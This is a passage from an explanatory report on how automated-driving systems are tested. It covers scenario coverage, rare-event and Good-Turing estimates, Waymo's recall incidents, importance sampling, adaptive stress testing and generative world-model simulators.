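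With n past cases, the smallest failure probability the method can guarantee with a finite margin is 1/(n + 1). With 999 cases, that is 1 in 1,000. To guarantee that a prediction fails no more than 1.09 times in 100 million, the engineers would need about 92 million recorded cases, all from the conditions in which the car will drive.

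## Coverage: how much of what can happen has been tested

A crash rate or a conformal margin supports claims only about driving similar to what was recorded, so engineers need to know what the record contains. Ten million miles on dry motorways provide good evidence about dry motorways but almost none about a flooded street. Coverage is how much of what can happen in the operational design domain a set of tests represents. To express it as a percentage, engineers would need a complete list of what can happen, which programmers have for ordinary software but nobody has for a road.

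### What coverage means in ordinary software

Suppose a program makes two decisions. If the gap ahead is under 40 metres, it brakes. Then, if the road is wet, it lowers its top speed. Statement coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests have run, and one test with a short gap on a wet road runs them all. Branch coverage also requires each decision to go both ways, which takes a second test with a long gap on a dry road. Trying every path through the program takes four tests.

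Full coverage does not make the program correct. If the braking distance should have been 60 metres in the wet, all four tests might still pass. But the source code lists every line and branch, so the programmer knows exactly which ones no test has reached.

A tester learns almost nothing about a trained network from statement coverage. The network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph is enough for full coverage. Testers could instead record which units are on for each image. But the smallest steering network in the fog study by Ghalan and colleagues has 5,152 units, so it has up to 2^5,152 on-off patterns, a number with 1,551 digits. Many of those patterns can never occur, and nobody knows which of the others matter on a road.

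### From miles to combinations

Testers of driving systems therefore look at what happens around the car. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operational design domain. In practice, people use the term for counts of several different things.

Miles driven are the crudest measure of coverage, because a fleet can drive the same easy roads repeatedly. Engineers learn more by listing the road types, weather and lighting in the system's operating domain and checking that the tests include each one. But a test on a rainy night with no other traffic would count as covering both rain and night without testing much.

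Scenario types describe what road users do. A large American study of everyday driving, SHRP2, sorted dangerous encounters into 95 conflict types, such as a car turning across another's path. Within a single type, a crash can be easy or impossible to avoid, depending on values such as speed and distance. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and holds its speed, and the car behind responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car is 5 m/s slower, the car behind uses up less than 5 metres of the gap. If it is 15 m/s slower, the car behind would need a gap of 26 metres to avoid a crash, so it hits the first car. Testers who have tried only the 5 m/s difference have covered the type "cut-in", but not the parameter values that cause a crash.

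Yildiz and colleagues describe several attempts to measure coverage at this finer level. GUARD fits a statistical model to past test results to map which parameter values are safe, without dividing each parameter into fixed steps. PhysCov combines the car's sensor readings with its physical limits to estimate which part of its surroundings mattered during a test drive. Yildiz and colleagues object that such methods are hard to move to another system because they often depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model of the environment.

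### Ten factors with five levels each

Conditions and parameter values also combine. Suppose testers describe a scene by ten factors, such as rainfall, light, road surface and the speed of the nearest cyclist, and allow five levels for each. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

At one minute per test, simulating every combination of ten factors would take one computer 18.6 years, or a thousand computers a week. Ten factors are therefore manageable in simulation, but not on a test track, where tests of half an hour each would take 557 years. With fifteen factors, the thousand computers would need 58 years, and with twenty they would need about 180,000 years.

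Five levels are also coarse. Ghalan and colleagues found the largest steering shift for one of their networks at a fog strength of 0.41, which a tester who tried only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have missed.

In pairwise testing, testers choose a set of tests in which every level of each factor appears with every level of every other factor at least once. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Standard designs need fewer than 50, which is about 200,000 times fewer than testing every combination of all ten factors.

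The saving depends on the assumption that any failure needs at most two particular levels to trigger it. If a failure needs three, such as rain, low sun and a white lorry, 50 tests include at most 40 per cent of the possible triples and may easily miss the one that causes the failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found some support for the assumption in ordinary software, where one or two conditions triggered most of the failures they studied and none needed more than six. There is little reason to expect the same pattern in a trained network, because it doesn't branch on conditions that somebody wrote down, as those programs did.

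Pairwise testing also covers only the factors on the list. If nobody thought of flooding, no pair includes it.

### Labelling what a fleet has already met

A company with a large fleet has recordings of many situations, but it has to find out which situations they contain. Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro built SCOUT to do this quickly. A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label the conflicts in one short scene, and a large model that processes images and text takes about 69 seconds on one graphics processor. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds because it is a small network that uses features the car's perception software has already calculated.

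The researchers used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet with safety drivers, and 68 of the SHRP2 conflict types. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes. The researchers trained the large model on 8,000 of these and used it to label the remaining 80,000 scenes, which they then used to train and check SCOUT. On 2,000 held-back scenes, SCOUT reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right (82 per cent for SCOUT) with the share of the right labels that it finds (79 per cent).

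These figures measure labelling, not safety. A scene labelled "turn across path" shows that the car met such a turn, not that it would handle the next one. Labelling errors matter most for rare types. If a conflict appears in 10 of 90,000 scenes and a labeller wrongly adds it to one scene in a thousand, the count is about 100, and a situation the fleet has hardly met looks well covered. Yildiz and colleagues report averages over groups of types, which don't show how often this happens.

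SCOUT also recognises only the types on its list. SHRP2's types mostly describe how the paths of vehicles meet, so a fleet could have encountered all 68 types without approaching a closed lane or a flooded road.

### Choosing what to examine first

If testers cannot examine everything, they can start with the conditions most likely to be dangerous. Fabian Hüger of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, describes a way to do this in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (2026). Engineers list risky conditions, such as pedestrians half hidden by vehicles, and give each a weight. The weight is higher when missing a pedestrian would do more harm, when the condition is more common, when pedestrians are harder to detect in it, and when good average results could make people trust the system too much. Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest conditions, then cut the list to six by hand.

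He tested the method on 1,000 street images and a small pedestrian detector called YOLOv8n. He used simple signals, such as image brightness or the size of the people detected, to determine which conditions applied to each image. He then chose 200 images at random, 200 by a simple rule meant to imitate a human tester, and the 200 with the highest risk scores.

| | Random | Simple rule | Highest risk |
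|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian in a listed risky condition | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of all pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Images with small or distant pedestrians | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Night images | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Images with glare | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

Most of the rise from 34.0 to 98.5 per cent follows from the definition rather than from a better way of finding failures. An image counts only if it shows a listed risky condition, and 634 of the 1,000 images show none, so a random choice of 200 would contain about 73 images that could count. In Hüger's random set 68 did count, so nearly every eligible image contained a missed pedestrian. This detector missed so many people that its failures were easy to find. Hüger warns against reading the figure as a general measure of performance.

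The method may still save a tester time when used with a better detector, but it relies on the detector's own output to identify images with small, crowded or half-hidden pedestrians. If the detector detects nobody, the image may get a risk score of zero even though the street is full of people. Hüger acknowledges that the signals and the detector may fail in the same way.

His reporting rule is probably more useful than the percentage. He asks testers to publish, next to each result, how many examples they had of each risky condition. His own data had only two images taken at night and three with glare, so he says the results are weak evidence about both conditions. A company that followed this rule and quoted one average for a domain that includes night driving would also have to show how few of its test examples came from night driving.

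### Many situations, each of them rare

Lists and weights work best if a few situations cause most of the danger. Driving may instead have a heavy tail, which means that much of the risk comes from a very large number of extremely rare situations. A sofa in the road, a horse on a motorway and a traffic light on the back of a lorry are each rare, but a fleet that drives far enough will keep meeting situations like these.

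Koopman explained what this means for testing in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers commonly test a car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Whether this makes the car safe depends on how many different things can go wrong. Two imaginary worlds illustrate this. In both, the car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average.

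In one world there are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet has almost certainly met all ten, and once its engineers have fixed them the danger is gone. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has met about 100 surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing them all removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk, so the fleet still meets a new surprise about once every million miles.

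In the second world, a report that the company has fixed every known failure would be true but almost irrelevant. Real roads probably lie between the two worlds. The example also leaves out the possibility that a fix helps in situations similar to the one that prompted it. For instance, a better detector for unknown objects could handle both the sofa and the horse.

### Estimating the chance of something new

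An operator can get some idea of which world it is in by counting how many types of event it has seen only once. If N is the number of events in its record and N₁ the number of types that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Alan Turing devised the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good developed and published it. It works because an event picked at random from the record can stand in for the next one. That event is new to the rest of the record only if its type appears nowhere else, and the chance of picking such an event is N₁/N.

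Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and analysts sort them into 180 types, of which 60 appear once and 30 appear twice. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is then about 60/1,000, or 6 per cent. The standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, or about 1.1 percentage points, where N is the number of events and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice. The fleet logs an unusual event every 10,000 miles on average, so at first it would meet a new type about every 167,000 miles. Waymo's fleet, at its average rate for the year to June 2026, drives that far in about eight hours.

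If there were ten kinds of surprise, 100 events would include each kind about ten times, and the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, nearly every event would be the only one of its kind in the sample, and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent.

The estimate depends on how finely the analysts sort events into types. The sofa and the horse are both new if they are separate types, but they are repeats if "object on the road" is one type. The estimate also assumes that events are independent, which is not true of cars that run the same software on the same roads. If one badly marked closure traps three cars, the record contains three events of that type, so the type no longer counts as seen once and the estimate comes out too low.

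A 6 per cent chance of a new event also does not show how dangerous that event would be. Most unseen events may be harmless, but a fatal one may be among them.

### Freeway closures

When a car fails in public, its developers may not have foreseen the situation, may have foreseen it but not tested it, or may have tested it and missed the fault. Companies rarely publish their test lists, so determining which happened usually requires some inference. Waymo's recall filings contain more evidence than most.

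The longest series concerns roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

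Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one.

It did not end the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same active closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It has since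 recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers reported at the end of November that the only remedy so far was to keep them off freeways.

Road construction is a well-known freeway hazard, so even the April events were foreseeable. By November, Waymo had known of the problem for almost seven months and had released a fix. The company must have tested that fix in some form, so the autumn failures count as ones that testing missed, unless the tests left out the kind of closure that caused them.

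A tester's list might have a single entry for "freeway closure", but closures differ in their signs, lighting, cone spacing and the behaviour of other traffic. The cars had already failed at two different versions, a sign at a ramp and a line of cones beside an open lane. Engineers can test a hundred closures, mark the entry as done, and still not have tested the one that the car meets next.

### School buses and a software update

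American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. The cars also had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two behaviours conflicted after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car would stop or begin to stop for the bus, register itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while children might still be crossing.

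Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour, though they had not hit anyone.

Waymo had foreseen the situation. The obstruction feature predated the August release, but the failure appeared only when the car used the new predictions with the old feature at a stopped bus. Tests before the release evidently did not reveal the failure. Waymo does not describe those tests, but a test could have passed if it ended after the car stopped correctly for the bus and before it decided to move off. Like a driving record, test coverage for one version of the software may not apply to the next.

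The correction may also have been incomplete. In January 2026 Waymo cars again illegally passed a stopped school bus, and the National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). The regulator's query of November 2026 also concerns whether the correction was complete.

### A power cut across San Francisco

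The power cut mentioned in the previous section put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and those that waited for an answer blocked streets.

Waymo had therefore foreseen a dark traffic light, and its cars could usually handle one, but it had not prepared adequately for hundreds at the same time. A car tested alone at one junction would have passed, since a remote worker would have answered promptly. The outcome depended on the number of other cars waiting for help, which is not a feature of the junction and so would not appear on a list of road conditions, road users and weather.

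Other recalls followed from different situations. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* that on 20 April 2026 one of its cars, with no one inside, encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Because of this one event, Waymo reviewed similar situations and recalled about 3,800 cars. Earlier recalls concerned the movement of towed vehicles and the detection of poles. In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. It had already corrected the problem with a software update.

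Towed vehicles, poles, school buses, floods, roadworks and police signals have little in common, which is what a heavy tail would produce. But a handful of recalls can't establish that the tail is heavy, and none of these situations is especially unusual. The roadworks case also shows that Koopman's argument may overstate how much fixing failures one at a time can achieve, because it assumes that each fix works.

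### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, a method of verifying a system by automatically exploring all its possible states. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that testing any engineered system requires a coverage criterion, which shows that the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. Automated driving lacks the mature theory of coverage that traditional software has. Without such a criterion, he concluded, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

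He especially criticized companies that advertise 10 or 11 billion miles of simulated driving without an accident. In his view, simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle set-up. This criticism is fair, because a simulator produces only the situations its developers built into it, and a company can add a billion easy miles by running the computers for longer.

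Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, not counting variations in traffic or weather.

He has tried to supply what is missing. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues divide a drive into simple situations, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. For each situation, they calculate critical cases, in which the car has just enough room to go ahead safely. They reason that a car that passes these will also pass the easier cases, so testers can skip the easier ones. The method exposed collisions, software failures and traffic violations in four open driving systems, including Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.

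This would reduce an endless set of tests to a manageable one, but only if a car that handles the hard case also handles every easier one. That assumption is plausible for software that compares a distance with a calculated limit, but less safe for a trained network, as the larger steering shift in partial fog showed.

Sifakis has a stake in this debate, since he became chief scientific adviser to an AI centre at the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao in June 2026. Caocao plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from around a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030, and it promotes an approach that breaks safety down into parts that can be tested separately. But his objection applies to Caocao as much as to its competitors.

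### Crash rates as an answer

The natural reply to Sifakis is that a low measured crash rate is itself scientific evidence. A drug company can show that a drug saves lives without listing everything that can happen in a patient's body. Similarly, a fleet that drives millions of ordinary trips meets situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including types no engineer has thought of. Its crash rate reflects all of these without anyone having to list them. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes, described in the previous section, is strong evidence of this kind.

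This reply is right about crashes that are common enough to count, so Sifakis's conclusion is too sweeping. Crash rates can provide a scientific basis for calling a system safe, without a coverage criterion, if "safe" means having fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. They cannot support the claim that every dangerous situation has an acceptable outcome, because situations too rare to have occurred don't affect the rate.

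Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has often cited its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes when regulators question its safety. That comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it could not reflect the closure incidents in the freeway dispute, although the cars put road workers in danger each time. Before it lifts the restriction, California's Department of Motor Vehicles wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

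## Accelerated testing: searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can make any situation common in a simulator, including those too rare to appear in a fleet's record. They do this either to find failures and fix them, or to estimate how often the car would crash on real roads. A single simulated crash is enough to reveal a failure. To estimate a crash rate, engineers need to know how likely each simulated situation is in real traffic, so a program that is good at producing crashes may be useless for estimating their rate.

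### Estimating a one-in-a-million crash rate

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating a driving system's risk instead of trying to prove that it drives correctly. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it, whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people. Testers can avoid this question by using a simulator to measure how close the car comes to a collision, and how often it comes too close.

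In plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the simulator draws situations as often as they occur in real traffic, and engineers count the crashes. If a run ends in a crash with probability γ, the estimate from n runs has a typical relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million crash with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 million simulation runs, which would include about 100 crashes. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out that the number of runs needed grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

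Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Let P(x) be the real probability of situation x, and let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash probability is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability, q(x), leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x).$$

Engineers can therefore draw situations from q, called the proposal, and make dangerous ones as common as they like. They then count each crash as its weight, P(x)/q(x), instead of as 1.

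Suppose that in each run a neighbouring car cuts in sharply with probability 1 in 1,000, and the car ahead makes an emergency stop with probability 1 in 1,000, independently. The driving policy can handle either event but crashes if both happen, so the crash probability is one in a million. The engineers choose a proposal in which each event happens in half of the runs. Both events then happen in a quarter of the runs, so each crash has a weight of one millionth divided by one quarter, or 0.000004. In 300 runs the engineers see about 75 crashes, and the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. Its typical error is 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million runs of plain sampling.

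The ideal proposal distribution would produce only crashes, in their true proportions, so a single run would give the exact crash probability. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that constructing it requires knowing that probability in advance. In practice, engineers base the proposal on what they already believe about the car's weaknesses.

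### What happens when the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the same policy also hits pedestrians who step out from behind a van, and that this happens in three runs per million. The engineers don't know about this weakness, so their proposal leaves such pedestrians as rare as they are in real traffic. A test of 300 runs then has a 99.9 per cent chance of including no such crash. The engineers report one crash per million runs, with an error of about 10 per cent, when the true rate is four per million.

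They would see no sign of the problem in the results, because the margin of error is calculated from the variation among the runs they have seen. Importance sampling is still correct on average over a huge number of repeated tests, since a test that happened to include the pedestrian could produce an estimate thousands of times too high, but that doesn't help a company that runs the test once. If the proposal never includes the pedestrian, the estimate is too low even on average. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) therefore requires a proposal to include every situation that can lead to the rare event.

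The weights also require a real probability for every simulated situation. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic test systems rarely have a model that gives these probabilities.

Long drives add another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every decision the simulator has altered. Suppose that at each decision a driver takes one of two actions, with real probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent, and the simulator makes them equally likely. Each decision then multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5. After 20 decisions, the weights range from about one millionth to more than 3,000, so a few runs can dominate the average.

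### The curse of rarity

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues put a real car on test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic trained to create dangerous encounters. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that they removed uneventful driving from the training data and kept only the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The researchers reported that this could cut the miles needed for testing by 99.99 per cent.

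Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why removing uneventful driving helps. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust its weights. If only one example in a million contains a dangerous event, the other 999,999 add almost nothing but random variation. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, using all the examples makes the variance of the estimate at least a million times larger than using only the dangerous ones; in general, the factor is one divided by the probability of the event. This problem, which they call the curse of rarity, gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car supplies fewer dangerous events to learn from.

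They also argue that it doesn't matter whether dangerous events have a heavy-tailed distribution, a property central to Koopman's argument about fixing failures one at a time. Even if there were only ten kinds of failure, each could still be too rare for a network to learn from or a test to measure.

### What followed the *Nature* study

In October 2026, Liu's group published a full testing procedure based on this work. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how the procedure controls the weights. At each moment, for every action a nearby vehicle might take, the simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would take it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the simulator makes its dangerous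 actions more likely. All the other vehicles drive normally, so their decisions don't affect the weight.

For example, suppose a human driver would run a particular red light one time in 100,000, and the simulator raises this to one time in ten. If the challenger runs the light and the tested car hits it, the crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

The simulator estimates the chance of a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. This works well for situations that are dangerous for any driver. But if the tested car has a weakness that people don't have, the driver model gives the simulator no basis for making the situations that expose it more common. The failure appears only as often as it would in ordinary driving, as with the pedestrian behind the van.

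Recorded driving also contains too few crashes to show how real ones begin. The researchers therefore gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjusted these probabilities to match real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that this confirms the simulation's fidelity. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash data.

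### Autoware's crash rate

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They gave it the true positions of other road users, so the results reflect its planning and not its perception.

A first test covered 14 basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded driving and ranked possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases that needed almost no response and those in which a crash was unavoidable. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 per cent of cases, although the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones. They attach 95 per cent confidence to a pass, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will also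 pass similar ones. Ghalan and colleagues' results in partial fog show that this may not hold for a trained network.

The second test used the dangerous traffic. In about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. For example, when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware tried to replan its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

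These results are useful for improving Autoware, but they don't show how well importance sampling works for systems that rarely crash, where it is needed most. A system that crashes about once every 330 miles would have 100 crashes in roughly 33,000 miles, so plain sampling could have measured its crash rate. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 33 million miles.

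The researchers also tested two real cars at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten of its test cases, five with a turning car and five with a child-sized dummy. A car that failed one such case in four would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual cars and had several kinds of virtual crash, as it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues don't compare its crash rate on the track with its rate in simulation.

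### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who only want to find failures don't need an unbiased estimate, so they can use a more aggressive search. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search works like this:

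1. The simulator starts a scene, such as a car approaching a crossing.
2. A search program adds a disturbance, for example an error in the pedestrian's measured position.
3. The simulator moves the scene forward by one step, and reports the probability of that disturbance and whether the car has crashed.
4. The program receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
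5. If the scene ends without a crash, the program receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to one.
6. The program repeats the scene many times and learns which disturbances give the best total score.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the crash with the highest score is also the most probable. The search doesn't need access to the driving software's internals. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use it to check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

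Adversarial scenario generation applies a similar search to the behaviour of other road users. Engineers describe a scene by a few numbers, such as when a car cuts in and how fast it is going. They run the scene, measure how close the tested car came to a crash, change the numbers to bring it closer, and repeat. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from types of crash that occur in the real world. According to the paper, many earlier methods repeatedly search similar scenes, or settle on one dangerous case and miss worse ones.

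A search that ignores probability can always produce a crash by having another car swerve into the tested one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that even adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They found a wider range of useful failures by building knowledge about driving into the search's score.

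### Searching for failures in a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search program adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

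They compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses a type of network better known for generating images. The diffusion method starts with random sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that brought the vehicles closest together, trains the network to produce more like them, and repeats. The table shows the results after training.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
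|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0 | not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | −1,491 |

By the formula for failure-free driving, the 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that the truck crashes in fewer than about one run in 670. Both search methods needed far fewer runs to find collisions, not counting training runs.

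In adaptive stress testing, the search program chose errors that would cause crashes, so the 95 per cent is not a crash rate. Those errors were also less probable than the ones from the diffusion method, by a factor of about 10^599 based on the difference in log-probability, although part of that difference may come from runs of different lengths.

Such tiny probabilities arise when a crash needs many large errors in a row. In the truck study, the typical distance error is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. An overestimate of 6 metres or more has a probability of about 1 in 740. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is about 1 in 220 trillion. Engineers could reasonably ignore a crash that requires all five.

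Real sensor errors are often not independent. If glare causes one overestimate, it may also cause the next four, making the whole sequence nearly as likely as the first error. A model that assumes independent errors may therefore make a fairly common failure look too improbable to matter. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper limit that a sensor must meet, so they don't have to measure a particular sensor. That argument covers the size of the errors, but not whether they persist.

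The diffusion method found nine collisions. In four of them, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so changing the planner's braking at that point would not have helped. The other five were failures of the planner, which its developers can try to fix.

Diffusion methods can also miss failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a car at a junction crashed much more often with vehicles from the north than with those from other directions. The northern crashes soon dominated the training data, and the network missed the others. The researchers had to train a separate network for each direction.

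### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

All these methods depend on the simulator. Programmers traditionally built simulated roads, vehicles and weather by hand, as in CARLA, but a network that drives from camera images needs more realistic images than such simulators usually provide. One solution is to reconstruct a real street from recordings. The images look realistic near the recording car's path but become blurred or incomplete when the tested car moves away from it.

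Generative world models can create the images instead. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a network that generates video in response to a driving policy's actions. The policy plans a path, and a program called AlpaSim calculates where every vehicle will be. OmniDreams then generates the next camera images from a simple drawing of the lanes and vehicles, a text description of conditions such as the weather, and its own earlier images, and the policy plans again. NVIDIA trained the network on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. Engineers can change the weather by editing the text, or put an unusual animal in the road by editing the first image.

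Waymo (2026) built a similar simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. The simulator generates lidar data as well as camera images, and it can show situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's announcement contains many examples but no numbers comparing simulated drives with real ones.

These simulators may be least reliable in the situations engineers most want to test, because a network learns what happens next from examples, and ordinary driving contains very few crashes. At an average of 25 mph, 21,000 hours is about 525,000 miles, and human drivers would have one or two crashes over that distance at the Michigan rate. NVIDIA chose some of its recordings for rare conditions, so its data may contain more, but a few crashes aren't enough to learn how all the different kinds unfold.

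Waymo's answer is that Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, not just driving footage. This should help it show what an elephant looks like. It is less clear that this training helps it simulate how a lidar beam reflects off floodwater, how tyres grip on ice, or how a frightened driver reacts to a robotaxi. Engineers can check such details only against real measurements of the same situations, which the recordings lack. Guan and colleagues likewise warn that a world model's predictions can become inaccurate in the rare situations where a planner most needs them.

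### How well simulated results match real ones

NVIDIA tested whether driving policies rank in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec, its simulator based on reconstructed recordings. Four policies drove 501 scenes of 20 seconds each in both simulators. Their order by total collisions and departures from the road was the same in both.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Three of the four policies were the same network with four, two or one of its cameras, so their order was easy to predict. NVIDIA had built the fourth from OmniDreams itself. NuRec is also a simulator, and NVIDIA's argument that it is a good substitute for real driving depends on the test staying close to recorded drives. Collisions counted only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded trajectory, so a crash after a larger swerve was not recorded, even though the main reason for closed-loop testing is to see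 what happens after a mistake.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their crash rates wrong. If it halved every policy's crashes, the ranking would stay the same. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout, where a simulator can underestimate how often cars collide if the distances between them differ slightly from those in real traffic.

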